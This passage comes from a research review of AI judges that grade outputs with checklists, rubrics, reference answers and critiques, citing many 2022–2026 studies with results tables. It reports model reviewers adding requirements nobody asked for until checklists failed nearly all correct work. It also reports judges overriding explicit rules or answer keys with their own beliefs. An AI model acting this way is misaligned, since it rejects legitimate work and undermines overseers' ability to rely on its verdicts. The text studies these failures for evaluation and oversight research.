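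Having no checklist caused the opposite problem. When the instructions asked only whether a report was correct, all three judges passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a problem, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus passed 75.0%. The hand-written checks made the judges look for omissions. Sonnet caught 52.1% of all flawed reports with the first two checks, 74.0% with four, and all of them with six. It passed 95.8% of correct reports with each checklist, so a longer checklist need not be too strict if the added checks are relevant to the task.

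The choice of judge mattered more when the standard was vague. Asgari and colleagues also had the judges rate reports from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness, and counted only 5s as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

The rule for combining answers mattered too. On a larger set of 108 reports, another model-written checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports when every check had to pass, and 69.4% when the rule allowed one "no". But in the payroll example, allowing one "no" on the hand-written checklist would have passed three of the four flawed reports, because each of the three failed exactly one check.

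A developer who looked only at accuracy could miss how bad the 5.6% checklist was. Its balanced accuracy was only 52%, but its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of the outputs were flawed.

### Summaries and answers that people had labelled

The researchers had decided themselves which security reports were correct, so they repeated the test on two public datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, some with small factual changes. In one conversation Ann asks Mike to buy butter, and an inconsistent summary says she asked for ghee. RAGTruth contains news summaries and answers to questions based on supplied passages, and annotators marked any statements the source did not support.

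Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance. Sonnet then judged the outputs using no checks, the first three, the first six, or all ten.

| | SummEdits: correct passed | SummEdits: flawed caught | RAGTruth: correct passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
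| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The checklists mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Without a checklist, the judge's balanced accuracy was about 84% on both datasets. Only the three-check list on RAGTruth raised it, to 85%. The ten-check list lowered it to 68% on the same dataset.

Many of the false alarms on RAGTruth came from a check against inferences that went beyond what the source directly supported. It failed at least 21 of the 40 faithful answers, since answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference. For example, one user asked why the software company Oracle had two chief executives, and the passages reported that its founder had stepped down and named two successors. An answer that gave this as the reason failed two of the ten checks, although the annotators had accepted it.

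When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful outputs. It apparently weighed a doubtful inference against the rest of the output, which it can't do when an output must pass every check. The format had made little difference for the security reports, probably because those outputs clearly lacked what the model-written checks required.

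### Which checks do the work

Counting how often each check fails an output is misleading, because if three checks fail the same flawed report, each looks useful even though any one would have been enough. Asgari and colleagues therefore divide each failure equally among the checks that caused it. A check's catch credit is its share in failing flawed outputs, and its false-fail blame is its share in failing correct ones.

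The equal division comes from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose someone adds the checks to an empty checklist in random order. The verdict changes from pass to fail when they add the first check that the output fails, and that check gets the credit. If the output fails two checks, each comes before the other in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

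Their example has four checks, A to D, and five outputs. Outputs 1 to 3 are flawed, and outputs 4 and 5 are correct. The table leaves out output 5 because it passes every check.

| Check | Output 1 (flawed) | Output 2 (flawed) | Output 3 (flawed) | Output 4 (correct) | Catch credit | False-fail blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ½ | | | 1.50 | 0 |
| B | | ½ | ⅓ | | 0.83 | 0 |
| C | | | ⅓ | | 0.33 | 0 |
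| D | | | ⅓ | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The catch credits add up to the three flawed outputs caught, and the blame adds up to the one correct output rejected. Check A has to stay because it is the only one that catches output 1. Deleting D would lose no catches and would let the correct output 4 pass. Either B or C could also be deleted without losing a catch, but deleting both would leave only D to catch output 3. The figures therefore need recalculating after every change.

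The calculation requires only the judge's answers and one pass-or-fail label per output. But if none of the labelled outputs contain a particular error, the check for that error gets no credit, however important the check is.

### Repairing a checklist from inside

Asking a language model to review a checklist for gaps can make the checklist reject correct work. Asgari and colleagues had models review hand-written checks for four rounds, with instructions to look for ambiguities, gaps, and flaws that no check would catch. Before the review, the checks passed 35 of the 36 correct reports in the larger set (97%). After Opus reviewed them, they passed two (6%) in one run and four in another. They passed two after Haiku's review and 23 after Sonnet's.

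The reviewers had added requirements they thought belonged in a good report. The original checks for the 12 systems contained one requirement for advice on fixing a problem, and after Opus's review they contained 13. For the payroll system, three of the nine final checks failed every correct report. One required advice about the public folder, another a comment on logging in a second account, and the third a comment on minor missing protections.

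Model-written tests did not expose the problem with the model-written checklist, which initially passed only 5.6% of correct reports. A model wrote test reports along with the verdicts it expected, a judge graded the reports, and the model revised the checks wherever the judge's verdict differed from the expected one. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, yet after three rounds the checklist still failed 94% of the correct reports. The test reports that the model meant to pass included advice on fixing the problems, so the tests relied on the same mistaken standard as the checks.

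Outside labels improved the checklist. Opus revised it once after seeing 36 labelled reports from four of the twelve systems, along with the judge's answers. It was told that the labels came from security analysts. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and the checklist caught as many flawed reports as before. These figures include the four systems whose reports Opus had seen, but most of the improvement carried over to the other eight, where 75% of correct reports passed. The labels did not include reasons, so Opus had to work out that advice was optional from where the labels and the judge's answers disagreed.

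On RAGTruth, one revision using human labels similarly raised the share of faithful outputs that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, but one round of self-review then lowered it to 46.4%. On SummEdits, self-review lowered the share from 78.4% to 54.9% for the version revised with labels. The model wrote that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit", but those clauses reflected what human annotators had accepted.

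Self-review also tended to remove the wrong checks. Of the 186 checks that the models deleted from the security checklists, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had contributed to failing a sound report. When Opus could only delete or merge checks, the security checklists did not get worse, but merging lowered performance on SummEdits by about 8 points.

Asgari and colleagues also tried accepting revisions one check at a time. They protected checks that came from people or labelled examples, blocked the deletion of any check that caught an error the others missed, and blocked new checks that failed correct outputs. With these rules, nine of ten checklists that would otherwise have drifted stayed within five points of their starting quality on the eight systems held back for evaluation. In the tenth, Sonnet had rewritten a protected check so heavily that the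 matching program classified it as new. The differences between such methods are uncertain because each comparison used only 24 to 36 correct reports, but the fall from 97% to 6% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Errors the author did not foresee

The hand-written checks had a weakness that the planted flaws could not reveal. For each system, Asgari and colleagues added one more real security problem to the inventory without telling the people who wrote the checklists. In the payroll system, for example, the passwords for a backup account were more than a year old. A report that had been correct was now incomplete because it left out the new problem.

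The hand-written checklists passed all 12 of these reports. The checks covered only what the author had thought of, and the reports were still correct on every item. A longer list of the same kind would have helped only if it happened to include the new problem.

The checklist revised with labelled examples caught all 12. Some of the examples had involved an extra problem of this kind, so Opus had added an open coverage check. It tested whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory, except a few minor ones it listed as optional.

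Self-review usually removed or narrowed this check. Opus deleted it in nearly every system, calling it vague in one of its notes, and the checklist then caught three of the 12 incomplete reports in one run and one in the other. Sonnet replaced it with a list of expected items, which caught three. Haiku kept the check but sometimes added that the inventory contained no further weakness, and its version caught eight. These edits were reasonable given that the inventories the reviewers saw did not contain the extra problem.

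An open check leaves part of the work to the judge, who has to read the inventory and recognise that an old password is a weakness. A program that only matches listed phrases could not do this. The judge also needs a complete inventory, and an auditor of a real cloud system may not have a full list of settings to compare with the report. Without one, neither the author nor the judge can tell what is missing.

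### Criteria that change during grading

People also discover their standards partly by looking at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and then chooses automatic checks that match the user's grades. The practitioners were checking a model that picked out well-known entities, such as people and companies, from tweets.

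Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for what happened to the nine participants in their study, who needed criteria to grade outputs but changed those criteria as they graded. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output. One participant had not considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said such things are hard to know until you see them.

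Participants also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. They may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model, and the grades alone don't show which. Lowering the standard is dangerous for an overseer, because a model that makes the same mistake often enough could come to seem acceptable.

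Participants had at most 40 minutes to use the tool, so some criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions, as new cases do in a court.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta et al., 2026) uses differences between outputs to find requirements missing from a checklist. For example, a user wants a column of totals added to a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both pass a check that the totals are correct, but only the formulas will update when the data changes. Comparing the two attempts makes this missing requirement obvious.

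In tests on 259 spreadsheet tasks, the system's main set of checklists passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for simpler checklists that the same model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. The main set also rejected none of the outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, while the simpler checklists rejected 2.6%. The improvement probably came from how the system first wrote the main set, with detailed instructions and a view of how the original spreadsheet differed from the reference solution. It did not come from comparing different models' attempts, because the system had revised these checklists using one model's work, and such revisions left the grading unchanged.

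Hasanbeig and colleagues separately tested the comparison of attempts, using outputs from three models. AI reviewers examined 19 of the resulting repairs and judged that 11 were improvements, four were harmful and four made no difference. The method can also lead a checklist to accept a mistake that all three models made, because their attempts don't differ on it.

### Checklists written by models and by people

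A poor checklist can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the question alone, and 66.8% with one it had written after seeing eight sample answers. On a larger set of human preferences, both kinds of rubric lowered accuracy, from 67.1% with no rubric to 55.2% with one written from the question alone and 64.7% with one written after seeing samples.

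*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found small benefits instead. It tested seven judges on 1,147 pairs of answers, and all seven did better with rubrics they had written themselves than with no rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
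| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The results may differ because the studies selected different kinds of pairs. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded, which is why some judges scored below 50% without help. Even a mediocre checklist can draw a judge's attention away from these features. It helps less when both answers come from the same model and only one has correct reasoning, as in the difficult questions that Shen and colleagues used.

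Both papers found large gains from better criteria. Zhang and colleagues' judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by people for a specific question worked better than none, while models tended to write generic and incomplete ones. Showing the model existing rubrics for similar questions narrowed the gap between its rubrics and the human-written ones.

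One request in *RubricBench* was for a program to convert every possible query from one database language into another, which is unrealistic. The human-written checklist required the answer to admit this and state which queries it covered. The model-written checklist did not account for this problem and required particular programming tools. With the model-written checklist, the judge accepted an answer that falsely claimed to be complete and rejected an honest one.

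The annotators wrote their checks from the request alone, without seeing the answers. Setting criteria in advance can therefore still be useful despite criteria drift, at least when two people write them independently and a senior reviewer combines the results, as happened here. Judges using these checklists still chose wrongly in at least 15% of cases, partly because they sometimes applied the checks incorrectly.

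Experts also make mistakes when they write checklists. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models look for faults in 1,135 physician-written criteria from HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench based on clinicians' conversations with AI. By majority vote, the models judged 55.9% of the criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and judged that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the request implied. These figures are only suggestive, because the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty and no physician checked their judgments.

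Dixit and Hosseini's test of bundled criteria gives firmer evidence. Some criteria award full points for meeting "at least one of the following", and others for meeting "all of the following". The researchers split each bundle into separate checks that shared its points, then had the same judge regrade the same replies. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" bundles raised them by about 19. An "all" bundle applies an all-must-pass rule within a scoring system that otherwise gives partial credit. Splitting bundles did not change the ranking of the six models tested, so the choice matters most when a score must meet a fixed threshold. Only clinicians can say which version is right, since a physician may have bundled requirements because meeting only half of them would be useless to a patient.

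### Agreement without accuracy

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested clarifying the wording of checks that judges disagree about, using five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split existing rubrics into small clauses, found the clauses the judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human ratings.

On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more often. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, rose from about 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses from among the less contested ones had little effect, so the gain depended on which clauses Opus clarified. But the judges' agreement with human experts' ratings did not improve. On a scale from −1 to 1, it changed by −0.007, well within the margin of error. On medical conversations and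 everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

When a clause is ambiguous, the editor picks one reading and the judges follow it, but an editor who has seen no human ratings has little way of knowing which reading the experts intended.

Some disagreement may not come from wording. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' yes/no judgements about whether replies met particular criteria. The analysis left 81.8% of the variation unexplained, even after allowing for individual physicians interpreting particular criteria in their own way. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the unexplained variation was lasting disagreement and how much was inconsistency.

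Judges can also agree almost perfectly on a bad standard. In the security experiment, Asgari and colleagues had Haiku, Sonnet and Opus each apply the hand-written checklist after four rounds of review by Opus. All three passed 5.6% of the correct reports.

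## Do graders apply the rules they are given?

The judges of the security reports followed even an unsuitable checklist consistently, but the reports were short and the checks were clear. In other experiments, judges ignored the rule they were given or replaced it with their own. How often this happens depends heavily on the judge. The strongest recent models apply clearly written checks about as accurately as trained people do.

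### Guessing the verdict without the answer

A verdict on whether an answer meets a criterion should depend on the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a classifier could predict the verdict from the criterion alone. Four small models answered the medical questions in HealthBench, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether the answers met criteria written by physicians. The researchers then trained the classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria, without showing it any answers or conversations. On criteria held back from training, its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

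The classifier's plain accuracy looks less impressive because one verdict was so common. On answers from one model, Gemma, the classifier was right 82.6% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time.

The result does not prove that the judge ignored the answers. A weak model will usually fail a criterion that demands an exact dose and meet one that asks for a polite tone. Even if the judge read every answer carefully, anyone who had seen enough of its verdicts could predict them well from the criteria alone. Bagaria and colleagues also found that the criteria marked as unmet tended to be longer, but this may be because longer criteria often ask for more. They ran two reversal tests to separate these explanations.

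### Reversing the answer, then the rule

In the first test, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers for each criterion, one meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. This produced 493 usable pairs. A grader that applies the criterion should give the two answers opposite verdicts, as in the evidence test from the first section.

| Judge's verdicts | Share of pairs | Expected from coin tosses |
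|---|---|---|
| Passed only the answer meant to meet the criterion | 37.7% | 25% |
| Passed both | 21.7% | 25% |
| Failed both | 22.7% | 25% |
| Passed only the answer meant to violate it | 17.8% | 25% |

Counting the answers individually, the judge was right about 60% of them.

In the second test, the answer stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, it ruled that the answer met neither the criterion nor its opposite. Bagaria and colleagues count all of these rulings as errors, but some may be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions the drug meets neither "advises the patient to stop the drug" nor "advises the patient to keep taking the drug". The judge therefore probably made fewer errors than the second test suggests.

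The judge was also a small model from 2024, much weaker than the best judges now available. The researchers inspected the reversed items by hand, but a model as small as Mistral-7B may have written some faulty ones, which could explain part of the 17.8% of pairs that the judge got backwards. The results are mainly a warning to developers who use small models as cheap judges. They could run a reversal test on their own criteria to see whether they have the same problem.

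Written rules can also change verdicts a great deal. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, models graded how serious each omission was. Without a rubric, two generations of the same model family had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of 52 omissions that one model put in the middle grade, the other called 37 critical. With a rubric, two models from different families reached 0.66, though the two results come from different pairs of models.

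### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

One of the simplest rules for a judge is to mark an answer correct if it matches the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges still follow this rule when they believe the reference is wrong. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon. The researchers replaced him either with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, or with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The judge then graded two answers, one naming Buffon and one naming the replacement, and needed only to compare each name with the reference.

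The table shows the results for one set of science questions when the replacement was an unrelated answer of the same type.

| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with unrelated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

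Half of the answers matched the false reference and half contradicted it, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Qwen 2.5 72B scored lower. Even if it rejected every answer that matched the reference, it must have accepted at least 30% of those that contradicted it, presumably because it had learned in training that they were true.

The judges could compare answers well enough when the reference matched their own beliefs. In another version of the test, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and made its wrong answer the new reference, and the judge's grading accuracy hardly changed. Swapping the reference had a stronger effect when the replacement was a famous person and a weaker one for facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are probably less settled. Larger models were not reliably better, and in two of the model families the larger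 version was worse.

Knowledge can therefore make a judge worse at following rules. A program that compares names, or the man in Searle's room, would have made none of these mistakes. But the results for GPT-5 show that a judge can know a great deal and still follow the reference. Training a model to reason may help, since the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 14 points and the ordinary version lost 49. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on the science questions with unrelated references from 49 points to 66. More forceful instructions to use the reference reduced the loss to 34 points.

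Whether a judge should overrule the reference depends on which is more likely to be right. The reference should usually take priority if it is newer than the judge's training data or records something only the developer can decide, such as a company's refund policy. A judge that relies on its own beliefs in these cases will reject correct answers and may accept outdated ones.

A judge's knowledge is a safeguard against mistakes in the reference. More of it would have helped the models in the first section's physics experiment when they were given false solutions. A knowledgeable human marker would query an answer key that named Joyce John II as a goalkeeper. But this safeguard works best against absurd mistakes, and mistakes in real answer keys are more likely to be plausible. GPT-4o followed the false reference much more often when it was plausible, and 77.1% of its verdicts on the science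 questions then agreed with the reference.

A verdict of "incorrect" alone does not show whether the judge applied the reference or overruled it. The judge could instead apply the reference as written and separately flag any reference it judges to be wrong. A person could then check the flagged references, which would make use of the judge's knowledge without letting it silently change the rule. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

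### Accuracy by type of check

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately 18 models apply individual checks to long outputs. The outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and full transcripts of AI agents doing programming tasks, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled 2,458 checks as met or unmet, then settled their disagreements. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three leading models and one small one.

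| Type of check | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research: format | 95.6% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Research: numbers | 93.8% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 85.9% |
| Research: logic | 95.7% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 82.1% |
| Research: facts | 93.8% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| Coding: requested outcome | 84.7% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Coding: planning | 83.7% | 92.6% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
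| Coding: tool use | 90.3% | 89.7% | 81.8% | 59.2% |
| Coding: system and project rules | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 69.8% |

The small model was nearly as good as the others at checking the format of a report, but not much better than chance at checking how an agent used its tools. Checking tool use can require finding every relevant action in a very long transcript.

The two groups of people averaged 94.5% on the research reports and 90.5% on the coding transcripts, almost the same as the best model on each (94.7% and 89.4%). The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels came from their own answers. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original checks as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the results apply to well-written checks.

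Judges do much worse on disputed checks. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had four models grade answers against checklists and kept only the checks on which the models disagreed. They then tested other judges, along with GPT-4o, on those checks.

| Type of check | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | 77.1% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
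| Number or length | 78.6% | 86.6% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| Format and structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Order of items | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| General quality | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| Staying in a role | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| All checks | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

The choice of judge mattered more than the type of check. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, was the least accurate of the four judges overall. Some of the apparent errors may be correct verdicts, because the labels came from agreement among models. People labelled a sample of 160 checks and agreed with the models' labels on 85% of them.

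Format checks were the easiest type in the research reports but a weak point for most of these judges. Much of the difference is probably due to selection, because the test left out checks that produced no disagreement, and easy format checks would have been among them.

Judges can also lose accuracy when they have to apply several checks at once. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% when it judged each check separately and 70% when it judged the whole checklist together. The 12-point gap exaggerates the benefit of judging checks separately, because GPT-4.1's own separate verdicts helped decide the labels for the easier checks. On the harder checks, which two other models labelled, its balanced accuracy was 63% judging separately and 59% judging together.

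Peng and colleagues give better evidence, because people had labelled their checks. When judging five checks at a time on the coding transcripts, five of the six judges lost roughly 20 to 35 percentage points of accuracy, and the sixth also became less accurate. The effects on the research reports were smaller and mixed. But judging checks separately means rereading the transcript for each one, so a 20-item checklist would require reading about a million tokens for an average transcript.

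### Overlooked and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues read the explanations that leading judges gave for their wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error, one of which was that judges sometimes accepted an output that met only part of a requirement. For example, one check required a table row about a study to include the study's title, a statistical test called the F-test, and industry diversification. The row instead gave the market, the period studied and the main conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B passed the row, apparently because it contained the sort of information one would expect.

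Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error by adding a requirement. It failed a research report that correctly described GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code, because the report had not explicitly called the filter a necessary mitigation measure. The check did not require those words.

A judge can also replace a rule with one that seems more sensible. One coding check required the agent to address the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually good practice, but here, as with the false references, the judge's general knowledge led it to ignore an explicit instruction.

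The leading judges made different mistakes. On the coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook missing steps. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on average for research reports and 21% for coding. Comparing two judges' verdicts would therefore reveal most of their mistakes, because judges that answer yes or no disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. A person could then settle the disagreements.

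Asking the same judge several times helps less. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts evened out random variation and improved most judges by up to about four points on the coding transcripts. But GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding checks, and on those checks, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Changing the instructions has unpredictable effects. Telling judges to give a pass only for explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to clinical questions, found that more detailed instructions could improve a GPT-4o judge's agreement with experts about correctness, but broader instructions worked better for relevance.

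### Checks to give to a program

Pan and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for format checks, since some of these checks are surprisingly hard for language models. A program can count words, check that a list runs from oldest to newest, or search a text for a forbidden letter. It gives the same result every time and doesn't make exceptions because they seem reasonable.

A program can also do some checks on an agent's behaviour, because the transcript records each action in a standard form. One coding check required the agent to read a file before editing it. In one transcript, the agent created a file and then edited it without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the transcript on the grounds that the agent already knew what the file contained. A program that searched for a "read" action before each "edit" would have caught the violation. If the developer wants to exempt newly created files,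 the exemption should be in the rule, so that it applies to every transcript.

A program can't always perform a check labelled "format". One of Pan and colleagues' format checks asked whether a text took the form of a travelogue video script, which requires some idea of what such scripts look like. Other checks need to be split between a program and a judge. For the table row about the study, a program could find the row and confirm that no field was empty, but a judge would still have to decide whether an entry described industry diversification.

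### How consistently people apply written rules

People also disagree when they apply the same criteria. HealthBench's developers compared physicians' grades with one another and with those of a model grader, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model. By a simpler measure, whether everyone who graded a case gave the same verdict, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

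Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the cause. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, for example when a parent asked about a fever without giving the child's age. However, this explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

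*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two independent groups of physicians who applied the same criteria. The cases with low agreement often involved plausible replies that left something important implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. If the criterion does not specify whether implied advice is enough, one physician may pass the reply and another may fail it. Language-model judges face the same choice, and they may overlook or invent some requirements because the criteria are unclear on this point.

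*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues against treating experts' ratings as the truth, because experts can reasonably disagree. It instead compares a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. This is a fair standard for consistency, but a model that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another may still make different mistakes, and some of those could be more dangerous.

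Graders may also follow a rubric faithfully and still fail to identify the better work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers took part, and for each task a lawyer either scored the answers with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each pair.

| | Rubric | Choosing the better answer |
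|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers' judgements | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubrics may have been the problem. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, answers from different quality levels received the same number of points, so the rubrics mostly measured things the answers had in common. The lawyers' direct choices have a weakness too, because the better answers were usually longer. When the researchers lengthened the worse answers in a follow-up experiment, the results suggested that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answers was associated with length. This doesn't necessarily mean the lawyers were rewarding length itself, since thorough answers take more words.

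Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 apply the rubrics, and its ranking of the three quality levels had a correlation of only 0.20 with the lawyers' ranking. When scores are close, however, a few different decisions can change the order. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) tested three other model judges on individual rubric items from the same dataset, and the judges' rankings had almost no correlation with the lawyers' (0.07 at most).

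Non-experts can apply some written categories as consistently as experts if they pay attention. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts, careful non-experts, crowd workers and language models labelled the same texts. On texts where the models agreed, experts agreed with each other 93% of the time, careful non-experts agreed about as often, and crowd workers agreed considerably less. On texts where the models disagreed, agreement among experts fell to 60%, and agreement among careful non-experts fell by a similar amount. Checking where models disagree is therefore an inexpensive way to find texts that even experts find difficult.

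That study concerned labelling texts, and grading AI outputs can depend more on expertise. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examined AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Experts agreed more than lay raters about how soothing the replies were (0.80 versus 0.27). These two figures use different statistics, so the size of the gap is only approximate. On whether replies endorsed what the user had said, agreement was 0.40 among experts and 0.08 among lay raters.

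## Do critiques help a reviewer who could not find the error?

A reviewer who would never have found an error may still recognise it once someone points it out. A critic is a model that points out flaws in an output, so the reviewer only has to confirm an error, which is easier than finding one. Bob did this for the judge in the circuit debate by pointing to a single gate.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user wanted a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's location started with "/safedir", which looks sensible. The LLM critic flagged that a folder with a similar name would pass the same check. A reviewer who had missed the error can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir-old/passwords" also starts with "/safedir".

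*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is evidence that lets a limited checker evaluate the claim. A witness can be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer. The critique counts as valid only if the checker upholds it within a fixed amount of effort. In the example, the witness is the name of the second folder.

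A witness can show that an output is wrong, but there is no comparable way to show that it is right. If the critic finds no fault, the output may be right, or the critic may have missed an error.

Critiques help only if the critic finds real flaws and the reviewer can confirm them and dismiss invented ones. Both the critic and the reviewer can fail. *Tampered ML* (2026) had leading models compare pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and tended to favor detailed, conventional procedures even when those procedures contained the flaw.

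Some real flaws are also hard to confirm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to whether another is secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts may disagree about this, so a critic who calls the experiment irrelevant gives the reviewer little help.

A reviewer can rarely spot an invented flaw by looking for muddled reasoning. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people read model judges' explanations for wrong verdicts. They could infer the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of these explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%. The explanations were coherent but supported the wrong conclusion, so a reviewer has to check them against the output itself.

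### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran an early large test of the idea at OpenAI. They trained a language model on people's criticisms of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. For example, a summary written to answer a question about a story's setting placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

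In the main experiment, reviewers listed as many flaws as they could in summaries of texts of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques written by the model. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. Some of these writers deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect, and later checked whether the reviewers had found it.

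| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
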